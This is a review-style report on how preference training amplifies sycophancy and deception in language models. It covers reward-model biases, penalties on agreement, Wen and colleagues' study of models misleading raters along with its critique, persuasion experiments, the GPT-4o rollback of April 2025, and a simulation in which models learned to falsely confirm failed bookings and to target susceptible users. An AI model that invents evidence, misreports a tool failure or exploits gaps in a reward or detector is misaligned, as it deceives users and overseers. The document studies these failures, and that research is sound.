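Suppose the starting model endorses the antibiotics 30% of the time. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If agreement wins 60% of mixed pairs, the reward gap is 0.41, and optimization at strength 1 multiplies the odds by 1.5. This raises the odds to 0.64 and the endorsement rate to 39%. At strength 5, optimization multiplies the starting odds by 1.5 five times, and the rate rises to 76%.

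| Mixed pairs that agreement wins | Reward gap | Agreement at strength 1 | Agreement at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.41 | 39% | 77% |
| 58% | +0.32 | 37% | 68% |
| 55% | +0.20 | 34% | 54% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 22% | 5% |

The rows for 58% and 55% use the win rates of inappropriate agreement in hh-rlhf and Arena. Those rates are averages over many prompts, so the rows only illustrate how much a tilt of that size could grow. The bottom row shows that the same process can nearly eliminate the false belief if raters lean against it. The strengths have no natural unit, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

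The effect of optimization also depends on how often the starting model gives the bad answer. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimization has little to amplify when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge. If the model endorsed the antibiotics only 1% of the time, a 60% win rate would raise that to 7% at strength 5. The absolute change is small, but bad medical advice would be seven times as common.

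Best-of-N works differently because it depends only on how the answers rank. When N is 32, an answer that outscores 99% of the starting model's answers becomes about 23 times as likely, while one of middling rank almost never wins. In the simplified example, every endorsement outscores every correction. The best of four answers would then be an endorsement 76% of the time, even if the reward gap were only 0.01, because a correction could win only if all four answers were corrections. Real scores overlap, so a small gap has less effect.

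### Why winning most comparisons is not enough

When answers within a group have different scores, agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose the starting model has ten equally likely ways to endorse the antibiotics. Against a correction, nine of them win 60% of the time. The tenth, which perhaps recommends a double dose, wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so they average −0.09, and correction has the higher average score.

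This protects the user only if optimization is very weak. As optimization gets stronger, the outcome depends more on the highest-scoring answers in each group than on the group's average. In this example, agreement dips slightly at first, then rises above 30% once the strength passes about 0.1. Training makes the tenth endorsement rarer and the nine popular ones more common. By strength 5, the assistant endorses the antibiotics about 75% of the time, almost as often as it would if the tenth endorsement didn't exist.

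A rare, high-scoring correction can also reverse the trend in the user's favor, as Shapira and colleagues show with a similar construction. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, while 19 out of 20 corrections score 0 and the twentieth scores 2. Agreement rises from 30% to 47% at optimization strength 1 but falls to about 5% at strength 5, because the high-scoring correction replaces nearly all other answers. A few exceptionally persuasive falsehoods could likewise make agreement dominate under strong optimization. An audit that reports only how often agreement wins would miss both cases.

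### Measuring the gap in reward models

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added pressure from the user to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the model's previous answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers.

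On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrections. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The corrections scored higher on most prompts, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy.

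Style may explain part of the gap. The instructions for agreement told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, so those answers probably sounded more confident, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not control for length or tone. Some prompts are also poor tests of truthfulness, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

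The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts behavior. They split the prompts by whether the reward favored agreement or correction, then collected answers from a version of Llama 3 trained only with supervised fine-tuning and given no special instructions. As N increased, best-of-N selection produced more sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and less on the others. This is partly expected, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the test also shows that a gap measured on answers one model was instructed to write carries over to another model's ordinary answers. A version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version, but this compares only two models.

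A training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggests that whether training shifts inappropriate agreement up or down depends on what the reward favors. They randomly chose 20 values from a larger collection and used reinforcement learning to make a model emphasize or suppress each one. Emphasizing "self-expression" led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it did, while the reverse was true for "clinical precision" and "realistic expectations".

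Newer reward models still often favor agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues tested five models on questions that each could already answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best model preferred the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, and a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI did so 58% of the time. That model also chose the correct answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, so it seems to follow the user whether the user is right or wrong. The oldest model did worst, at 63%, but it chose the correct answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it, so many of its errors probably had little to do with agreement.

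### Where reward models exaggerate people's tastes

Shapira and colleagues' ideal reward model reproduces raters' preferences exactly. A real one can exaggerate them before optimization begins, as Zhou and colleagues' test of hedged phrases suggested. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such exaggeration using matched pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy.

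GPT-4o wrote both versions of each answer. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four open reward models. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60% of the time, while people preferred it 34% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The reward models also favored vague answers much more than people did, though the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise. Both people and reward models strongly favored lists.

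The preference for jargon may come from a weak pattern in the training data. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54% of the time. Jargon in those answers may have accompanied real expertise. In the matched pairs, where jargon added nothing, people mostly rejected it, but a reward model that had learned to associate jargon with good answers would still score the answers with jargon higher.

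The reward models didn't favor sycophancy more than people did. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, while AI judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. Even so, the reward models and the majority of people made different choices in about 41% of the pairs. The users in these prompts also expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, rather than clearly false beliefs. The evidence that reward models exaggerate people's preferences is therefore stronger for style than for agreement with a mistake.

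### A penalty on agreement

Even if a developer can't remove the bias from raters' choices, it may be possible to stop training from amplifying it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief:

corrected score = score − λ

All other scores stay the same. The penalty should be just large enough to keep agreement from rising above the starting model's rate. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained assistant less than any other way of preventing that rise. In the simplified antibiotics example, the penalty λ equals the reward gap of 0.41. Endorsements and corrections then get the same score, so the assistant endorses the tablets 30% of the time however strong the optimization is. If the reward already favors correction, the penalty is zero.

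Because the penalty is the same for every endorsement, it doesn't affect how corrections rank against one another, and the assistant can still learn to give clearer and kinder ones. But the penalty only prevents endorsements from becoming more frequent, so a model that started out endorsing useless antibiotics 30% of the time would continue at that rate.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It prevents average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

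Either version needs a reliable way to tell when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Without the first check, a developer would also penalize warranted agreement. The second check is difficult because an answer can support a belief without stating it, for example by mentioning only the evidence in its favor. Shapira and colleagues warn that an assistant can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. A reply that explains in detail how to take the antibiotics, but never calls them a good idea, might escape the penalty. The user would also find that kind of endorsement harder to recognize, so a poor detector could make sycophancy more manipulative.

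Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used the result to select the best of up to 32 comments on a poem. As the number of comments to choose from grew, the selected comment depended more on whether the user had said they liked the poem under the ordinary reward, but less under the penalized one.

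Papadatos and Freedman tested only feedback on poems and left the effect on answer quality for later work. They also caution that probes can be brittle. Fein and colleagues later tried to edit agreement out of reward models and failed.

OpenAI used a related method to train GPT-5, a commercial model. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's improvements. A passage from the card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive* explains that OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

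### Penalties that move the problem elsewhere

A penalty on one feature can make an assistant exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this for answer length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted points for every word fragment it produced. The strongest penalty shortened its average answer from 204 to 170 fragments, as intended. But its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice results would have missed the damage.

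The penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in this experiment, but length and sycophancy can be related. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 model replies to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, replies that endorsed the user's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than other replies. Rewarding brevity could therefore favor endorsement in some settings, and penalizing endorsement could make answers longer.

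Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such side effects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the outcome depends on what the assistant writes after training, which may be unlike anything in the test set. They recommend running best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning with the corrected reward, then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without creating another problem.

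### Repairing the training data with matched pairs

Developers can also try to correct the reward model by adding examples to its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, and the researchers kept the original chosen answer as the preferred answer. They then trained the four reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature.

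The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement with people.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models preferred it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
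| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

The repair clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, and the reward models' scores on a general benchmark barely changed. For sycophancy, the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though this could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models had already preferred agreeable answers slightly less often than people did.

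Another limitation is that the training pairs differed in more than the added feature. The rewritten answer had already lost the original comparison before GPT-4o made it more agreeable, so a reward model could rank the pair correctly without learning anything about agreement. Comparing two versions of the same answer would isolate the feature better, but the developer would have to know which version should win. This is easy to judge when the feature is pointless jargon, but much harder when it is agreement, because agreeing is sometimes right.

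*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses two kinds of artificial pairs to separate quality from surface features. In the first, a language model improves a rejected answer or worsens a chosen one in a single respect that matters to quality, and the better version is labeled as preferred. The second kind matches two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Since neither answer is relevant, the reward model should learn not to score one higher for having bullet points.

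For sycophancy, changing the user's claim may be more useful than changing the answer's style. A developer could pair the antibiotics question with one from a user who asks whether the antibiotics their doctor prescribed for a bacterial infection will help. An agreeing answer should lose in the first case and win in the second, even if its tone is the same. A reward model that always favors agreement, or always penalizes it, would get one of the two cases wrong.

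## Raters misled by a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes

A biased reward model does less harm if people can see that the answers it favors are bad, because they can reject those answers and developers will notice the problem when they read a few examples. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for a more serious failure, in which training produces wrong answers that people accept as right.

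### Two tasks and three rewards

In the first task, a model answered questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, it had to pick one of two possible answers and argue for it. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a benchmark that checks each program with 34 tests on average. The researchers used Llama 2 for the passages and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, both small models with 7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model further with reinforcement learning.

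The researchers tried two reward models on the questions about passages. One learned from 38,716 paired comparisons on Chatbot Arena, and the other from 8,525 single ratings of answers to this kind of question. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, without using human judgments. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters, while true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49.

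Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelance website Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge answers about a passage, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge programs. The first group had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The second group had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no rater saw the same question twice. Arena's paired votes shaped one of the rewards, but raters in the evaluation judged one answer at a time rather than choosing between two.

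### More approval without more correct answers

The table compares raters' verdicts before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 questions for each task. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| | Passages, Arena votes | Passages, single ratings | Programs, two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
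| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the Arena reward. Raters therefore approved of more answers from a model that had not improved at the task.

Random guessing would have given 50% wrong verdicts. Raters did only slightly better than that after the model was trained on Arena votes, and worse after it was trained on single ratings. The damage was also considerable in programming, where the reward used no votes or ratings. Other kinds of reward therefore also led to this problem, and at least one was worse than paired comparisons.

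Most of the raters (76%) made more mistakes after the model was trained with the Arena reward, so a few unusually gullible raters don't explain the result. The raters didn't put in less effort either. Those who judged passages used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers, and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the flawed rewards. On the passages, this training did not improve the explanations, and unconvincing ones often left raters unsure. The comparison suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers more convincing.

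### Invented evidence and hard-to-read code

The passage model made up evidence even before reinforcement learning, but raters often found that evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. After reinforcement learning, its made-up evidence was more convincing. One question asked what would happen if money were redirected toward open-access journals. The trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater agreed because of the "statement and statistics". The equivalent in the antibiotics example would be a version of answer A that cites an imaginary clinical trial.

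The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, its arguments contradicted themselves less often, and their errors in reasoning were harder to spot.

In programming, the trained model's faulty code often passed every test that a rater wrote. For one problem, its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its code was clearly organized, so raters could easily find the mistake. Incorrect programs from the trained model had fewer separate functions, more tangled logic, and fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first.

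An invented quotation counts as manipulation under the definition that doesn't require intent, because it persuades raters by taking advantage of their lack of time to check it. Tangled code is less clearly manipulative. It makes errors harder to find, but the model may have learned to write that way for other reasons.

Such answers may also be hard to detect automatically. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, as Papadatos and Freedman did for sycophancy. Probing had been nearly perfect at spotting faulty code from a model that researchers deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with the flawed programming reward.

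### Hurried raters and missing passages

The three-minute limit makes the results on passages look worse than they might be in other settings. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues note that public voters often spend only about a minute on a judgment. They did not test longer limits or more skilled raters, and they acknowledge that either could change the results. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

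*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), a critique of the study, found a more serious problem in the code. During reinforcement learning, the model was given at most the first 482 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that this was too little to determine the right answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it.

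Even a reward model trained on flawless votes could not have identified the right answer without the passage. The experiment therefore can't show that a bias in Arena's votes caused the model to learn to mislead people.

Chandna and colleagues first reran the training with the Arena reward and the original code. As in the original study, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others, so its answers no longer depended on the questions.

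They then gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Their new prompts described a check on whether each quotation appeared in the passage, which should make invented evidence easier to penalize. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

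To see how much the missing text mattered, they cut the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy. The newer model or the new prompts may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the Arena setup and didn't repeat the evaluation with people. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, so the most important measure, how many wrong answers raters accept, remains untested with the corrected code. They also found that the programming model received incomplete prompts about a third of the time and could write no more than 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why raters struggled to read it.

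The original team replied that it had deliberately given the reward models limited information, to imitate people who can't check a long text in the time they have. It had not instructed the models to deceive anyone, shown them examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. The team also said that shortening long inputs is common in training software. But the published study didn't mention either choice. In the earlier research the team cited as precedent, judges who couldn't read the whole passage had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

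The critique leaves little support for the claim that ordinary RLHF produces models that mislead raters. The study is better evidence of what happens when a reward can't distinguish true claims from false ones. The model learned to argue more convincingly, and raters who had the passage but not enough time to read it believed more of its wrong answers. Something similar could happen with paired comparisons whenever raters judge claims they can't or don't check.

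The critics don't dispute the general risk, which Carroll had raised in 2023. Other training experiments have found a similar trade-off between approval and honesty. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). That study measured satisfaction with single ratings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of paired choices either.

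### Training on the message an audience picks

A more direct test is to train a model on the more popular of two messages and see whether its messages become less truthful. El and Zou (2025) did this with a simulated audience in *Moloch's Bargain*. Small Qwen and Llama models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people, each choosing between two messages, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the majority's choices. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or misleading claims.

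| Share with false or misleading claims | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

The share of messages with misleading claims rose in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. But most messages still contained no such claims, and the increases don't closely match the gains in popularity. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won only 50.1% of comparisons with the original model's. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading.

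El and Zou also showed people two sales pitches written by Llama and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. One came from the original model and the other from a version that had also learned to predict the audience's comments. People chose the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of that version's pitches, up from 2.3%, so people must have preferred most of them for other reasons. The experiment suggests that training on an audience's choices can make false claims more common even if those claims aren't why the audience prefers a pitch.

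### Selecting replies that change minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) rewarded persuasion itself. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale. Most then talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and everyone rated their agreement again.

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This is best-of-N selection, but it ranks replies by predicted persuasion instead of predicted approval.

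With two Llama models, selection moved opinions another 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice.

When Hackenburg and colleagues instead fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points, but persuasion didn't increase significantly. The loss of accuracy therefore came from choosing replies by their predicted effect, not from training on persuasive material in general.

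The false claims seem to have been mostly a by-product of making more claims. Selection led the Llama models to make about one more factual claim per conversation. Across the experiments, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but they also tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

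When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate, but it changed people's minds no more than before. This suggests that being false didn't make claims more persuasive. A reward for persuasion can therefore produce more false claims without favoring them over true ones, as long as it favors making many claims and the model gets some of them wrong.

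Raters' choices don't directly measure persuasion, because a rater can pick an answer that didn't change their mind or reject one that did. The experiment shows what a model might learn if its reward closely tracked persuasion, but not how closely ordinary preference data tracks it. An argument can also persuade someone without manipulating them.

### Many claims and little checking

More recent models are persuasive without special selection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in written conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 8.2 points more than ordinary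 online workers.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with an unrelated conversation, while talking with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

Much of the AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost immediately. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and made it wait a minute and a half before replying, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI used fewer emphatic expressions than the human persuaders, so confident wording didn't explain its advantage.

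Participants were poor at noticing when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at just 0.05 with participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. People who judge AI answers may have the same weakness, especially with long answers. Length influenced Arena's votes much more than tone did, and longer answers may appeal to voters partly because they usually make more claims.

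However, the participants weren't acting as raters. They discussed contested policies, nobody asked them to check facts, and they had no competing answer to alert them to errors. The persuaders were also trying to change people's minds, which most assistants aren't supposed to do when answering an ordinary question.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences may therefore depend on how often people talk with AI. This fading protects preference data less, because raters record their choices soon after reading the answers.

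## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' approval and had also relied on users' approval when deciding to release it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called that explanation "paper thin". OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

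### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, finished the next day and spent the weekend monitoring how people used it. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to limit the harm. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

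OpenAI writes that the updated model not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while before the update, and the update made this much worse. Restoring the old version therefore didn't eliminate the problem.

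### Several changes in one update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. Each update often combines many small training changes that OpenAI has tested separately. The April changes included better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent data.

OpenAI's reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

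OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Separate tests could miss this. As an invented example, suppose the old training favored answer B, the correction in the antibiotics example, by 1 point, and each of three changes moved the balance 0.4 points toward answer A. Any one change alone would leave B ahead by 0.6 points, but all three together would put A ahead by 0.2.

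OpenAI thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because users' feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. Neither account of the update gives the reward weights or describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it isn't known how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

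### The tests before release

Before releasing a model, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of prompts, which it calls offline evaluations, and had experienced staff talk with it. Separate safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of ordinary users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares results from groups given different versions.

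The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The A/B test suggested that people liked the new model.

Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. The hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favorable numbers. It decided to go with the numbers, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

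### How thumbs and A/B tests differ from paired labels

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is more like a single rating than a paired comparison, except that users choose whether to rate an answer at all. Someone with a cold who receives answer A does not see answer B beside it, and can press thumbs-up long before finding out whether the antibiotics help.

OpenAI used A/B tests to compare models across groups of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns and choices between answers shown side by side. It used the results to decide whether to release the update. A paired label instead records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred, and it is used as training data.

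The incident is good evidence that user approval can fail both as a training target and as a test of the result. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rewarded answers that users liked, and the A/B test then measured whether users liked the answers. If users enjoy unwarranted praise, it improves both the ratings and the test results. The testers noticed a problem because they used a different standard, their own sense of how the assistant should behave.

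Users turned against the update only after it had reached everyone. They may have liked individual replies and then grown tired or suspicious of constant praise, which would fit OpenAI's remark that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who complained publicly may also have been unlike those in the test. OpenAI did not publish the test's results or say how long it lasted.

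None of this is direct evidence about paired labels. OpenAI doesn't explain what its main reward signal was. If it came from paired comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF, those comparisons had been restraining sycophancy until the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and other changes weakened their influence. The side-by-side choices in the A/B test are closer to paired labels, but OpenAI did not report them separately. The incident fits better with the *Science* experiments, in which people who saw only one piece of advice rated it higher when it endorsed them.

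### A simulation of training on thumbs

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested how training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could affect a model without the update's other changes (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies.

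The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples and so doesn't need pairs. In each round, they collected new conversations and trained the model on those that the simulated users had especially liked or disliked. They used four kinds of conversation and at first assumed that every user would reward the harmful behavior.

| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
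|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a harmful urge | Support for acting on it | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | No mention of the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful for the first time | A good experience after doing it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

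The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues argue that the flawed feedback, not the training method, causes the behavior, and a different method gave similar results in early trials.

The booking conversations are the clearest case of manipulation, because the model wins approval by falsely confirming a booking when the simulated user can't see that the tool has failed. The model also learned a less obvious tactic, asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The political conversations are weaker evidence, since the model was already quite sycophantic in them before training. The advice conversations relied on the assumption that the harmful choice always leads to a good experience in the short term, which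 the researchers themselves call unrealistic.

### Targeting a few susceptible users

Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to use drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with two kinds of user. Some had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice.

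Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them, encouraged harmful behavior almost only with them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This pattern earns the highest possible reward because each group gets the reply it likes. Any detail in the descriptions that distinguished the two groups was enough for the model to treat them differently, even if it didn't mention gullibility.

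An A/B test could easily count such a change as an improvement. Suppose 1,000 people try a model and 600 approve of it, including 12 of the 20 susceptible users. If a new version wins the approval of all 20 and nothing changes for the other 980, approval rises from 60% to 60.8%. Nobody could tell from the average that the gain came from harming those 20 people. GPT-4o's sycophancy, in contrast, was widespread enough that users noticed it within days.

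All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers had set them up to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how many people give such feedback. The researchers considered an experiment with real users too costly and possibly unethical.

They expect paid raters to be harder to exploit in this way than users. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The exception is when raters hold the conversation themselves, as they did in Anthropic's early interface and do in Arena, because their messages give the model information about them. A model could in principle learn the same kind of targeting from paired data collected this way, though the simulation did not include paired choices.

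### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to every round of training. They took the comparisons in hh-rlhf and a similar dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and split each pair into a good example and a bad one. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have believed the safeguard was working.

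The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was best in every setting, and combining their strengths didn't reliably help.

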